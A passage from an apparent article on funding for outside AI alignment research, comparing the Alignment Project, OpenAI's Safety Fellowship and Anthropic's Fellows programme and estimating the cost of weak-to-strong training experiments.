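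The Alignment Project is open to almost anyone, and its first round drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It requires more of applicants than the Fast Grants did. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals, worked with the applicants on their plans and budgets, and then sent full versions to expert reviewers. The 41 shortlisted projects that received no award form the kind of comparison group the Fast Grants lack. By tracking them, the institute could learn something about the effect of its funding.

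Its topics are broader and more theoretical than OpenAI's were in 2023, and include economics, cognitive science, cryptography and the theory of computation. One project applies the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems, and another aims to make the outcome of training more predictable. A theorist working on weak teachers could reasonably apply under learning theory, but would compete with applicants in all these other fields.

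OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is three quarters the size of the Fast Grants fund. If Eric Schmidt did pay half of that fund, the $7.5 million is also more than OpenAI itself spent on outside researchers in 2024. Schmidt Sciences, another of his philanthropic organisations, backs the Alignment Project too. OpenAI has no say in which projects win this time, so its renewed funding of outside research does not revive its old team's agenda.

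The Safety Fellowship shows more clearly what OpenAI wants from outside researchers. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, which suits people who test finished models. Weak-to-strong experiments often require a new loss function or inspecting the student's activations, so a fellow would probably have to run them on an open model. Fellows must finish a paper, benchmark or dataset by 5 February 2027.

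Anthropic also has a Fellows programme, which pays outside researchers to work on safety for several months with company mentors. It may be a more natural route into this subject than OpenAI's fellowship, since Anthropic hired several of the 2023 paper's authors and has continued to publish on training with weak labels or none. It is unclear how many of its fellows work on the problem.

Much of the research never depended on funding schemes like these. Huawei, Ping An and Alibaba employed some of the researchers, and universities and general science funders supported others. The experiments have also become cheap. Anthropic reported that its April 2026 experiment cost $22 per hour of AI agent work, including model training. At that rate, an average Fast Grant of $200,000 would buy about 9,000 hours, enough to repeat the whole experiment eleven times, not counting the cost of paying people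 to check the results.
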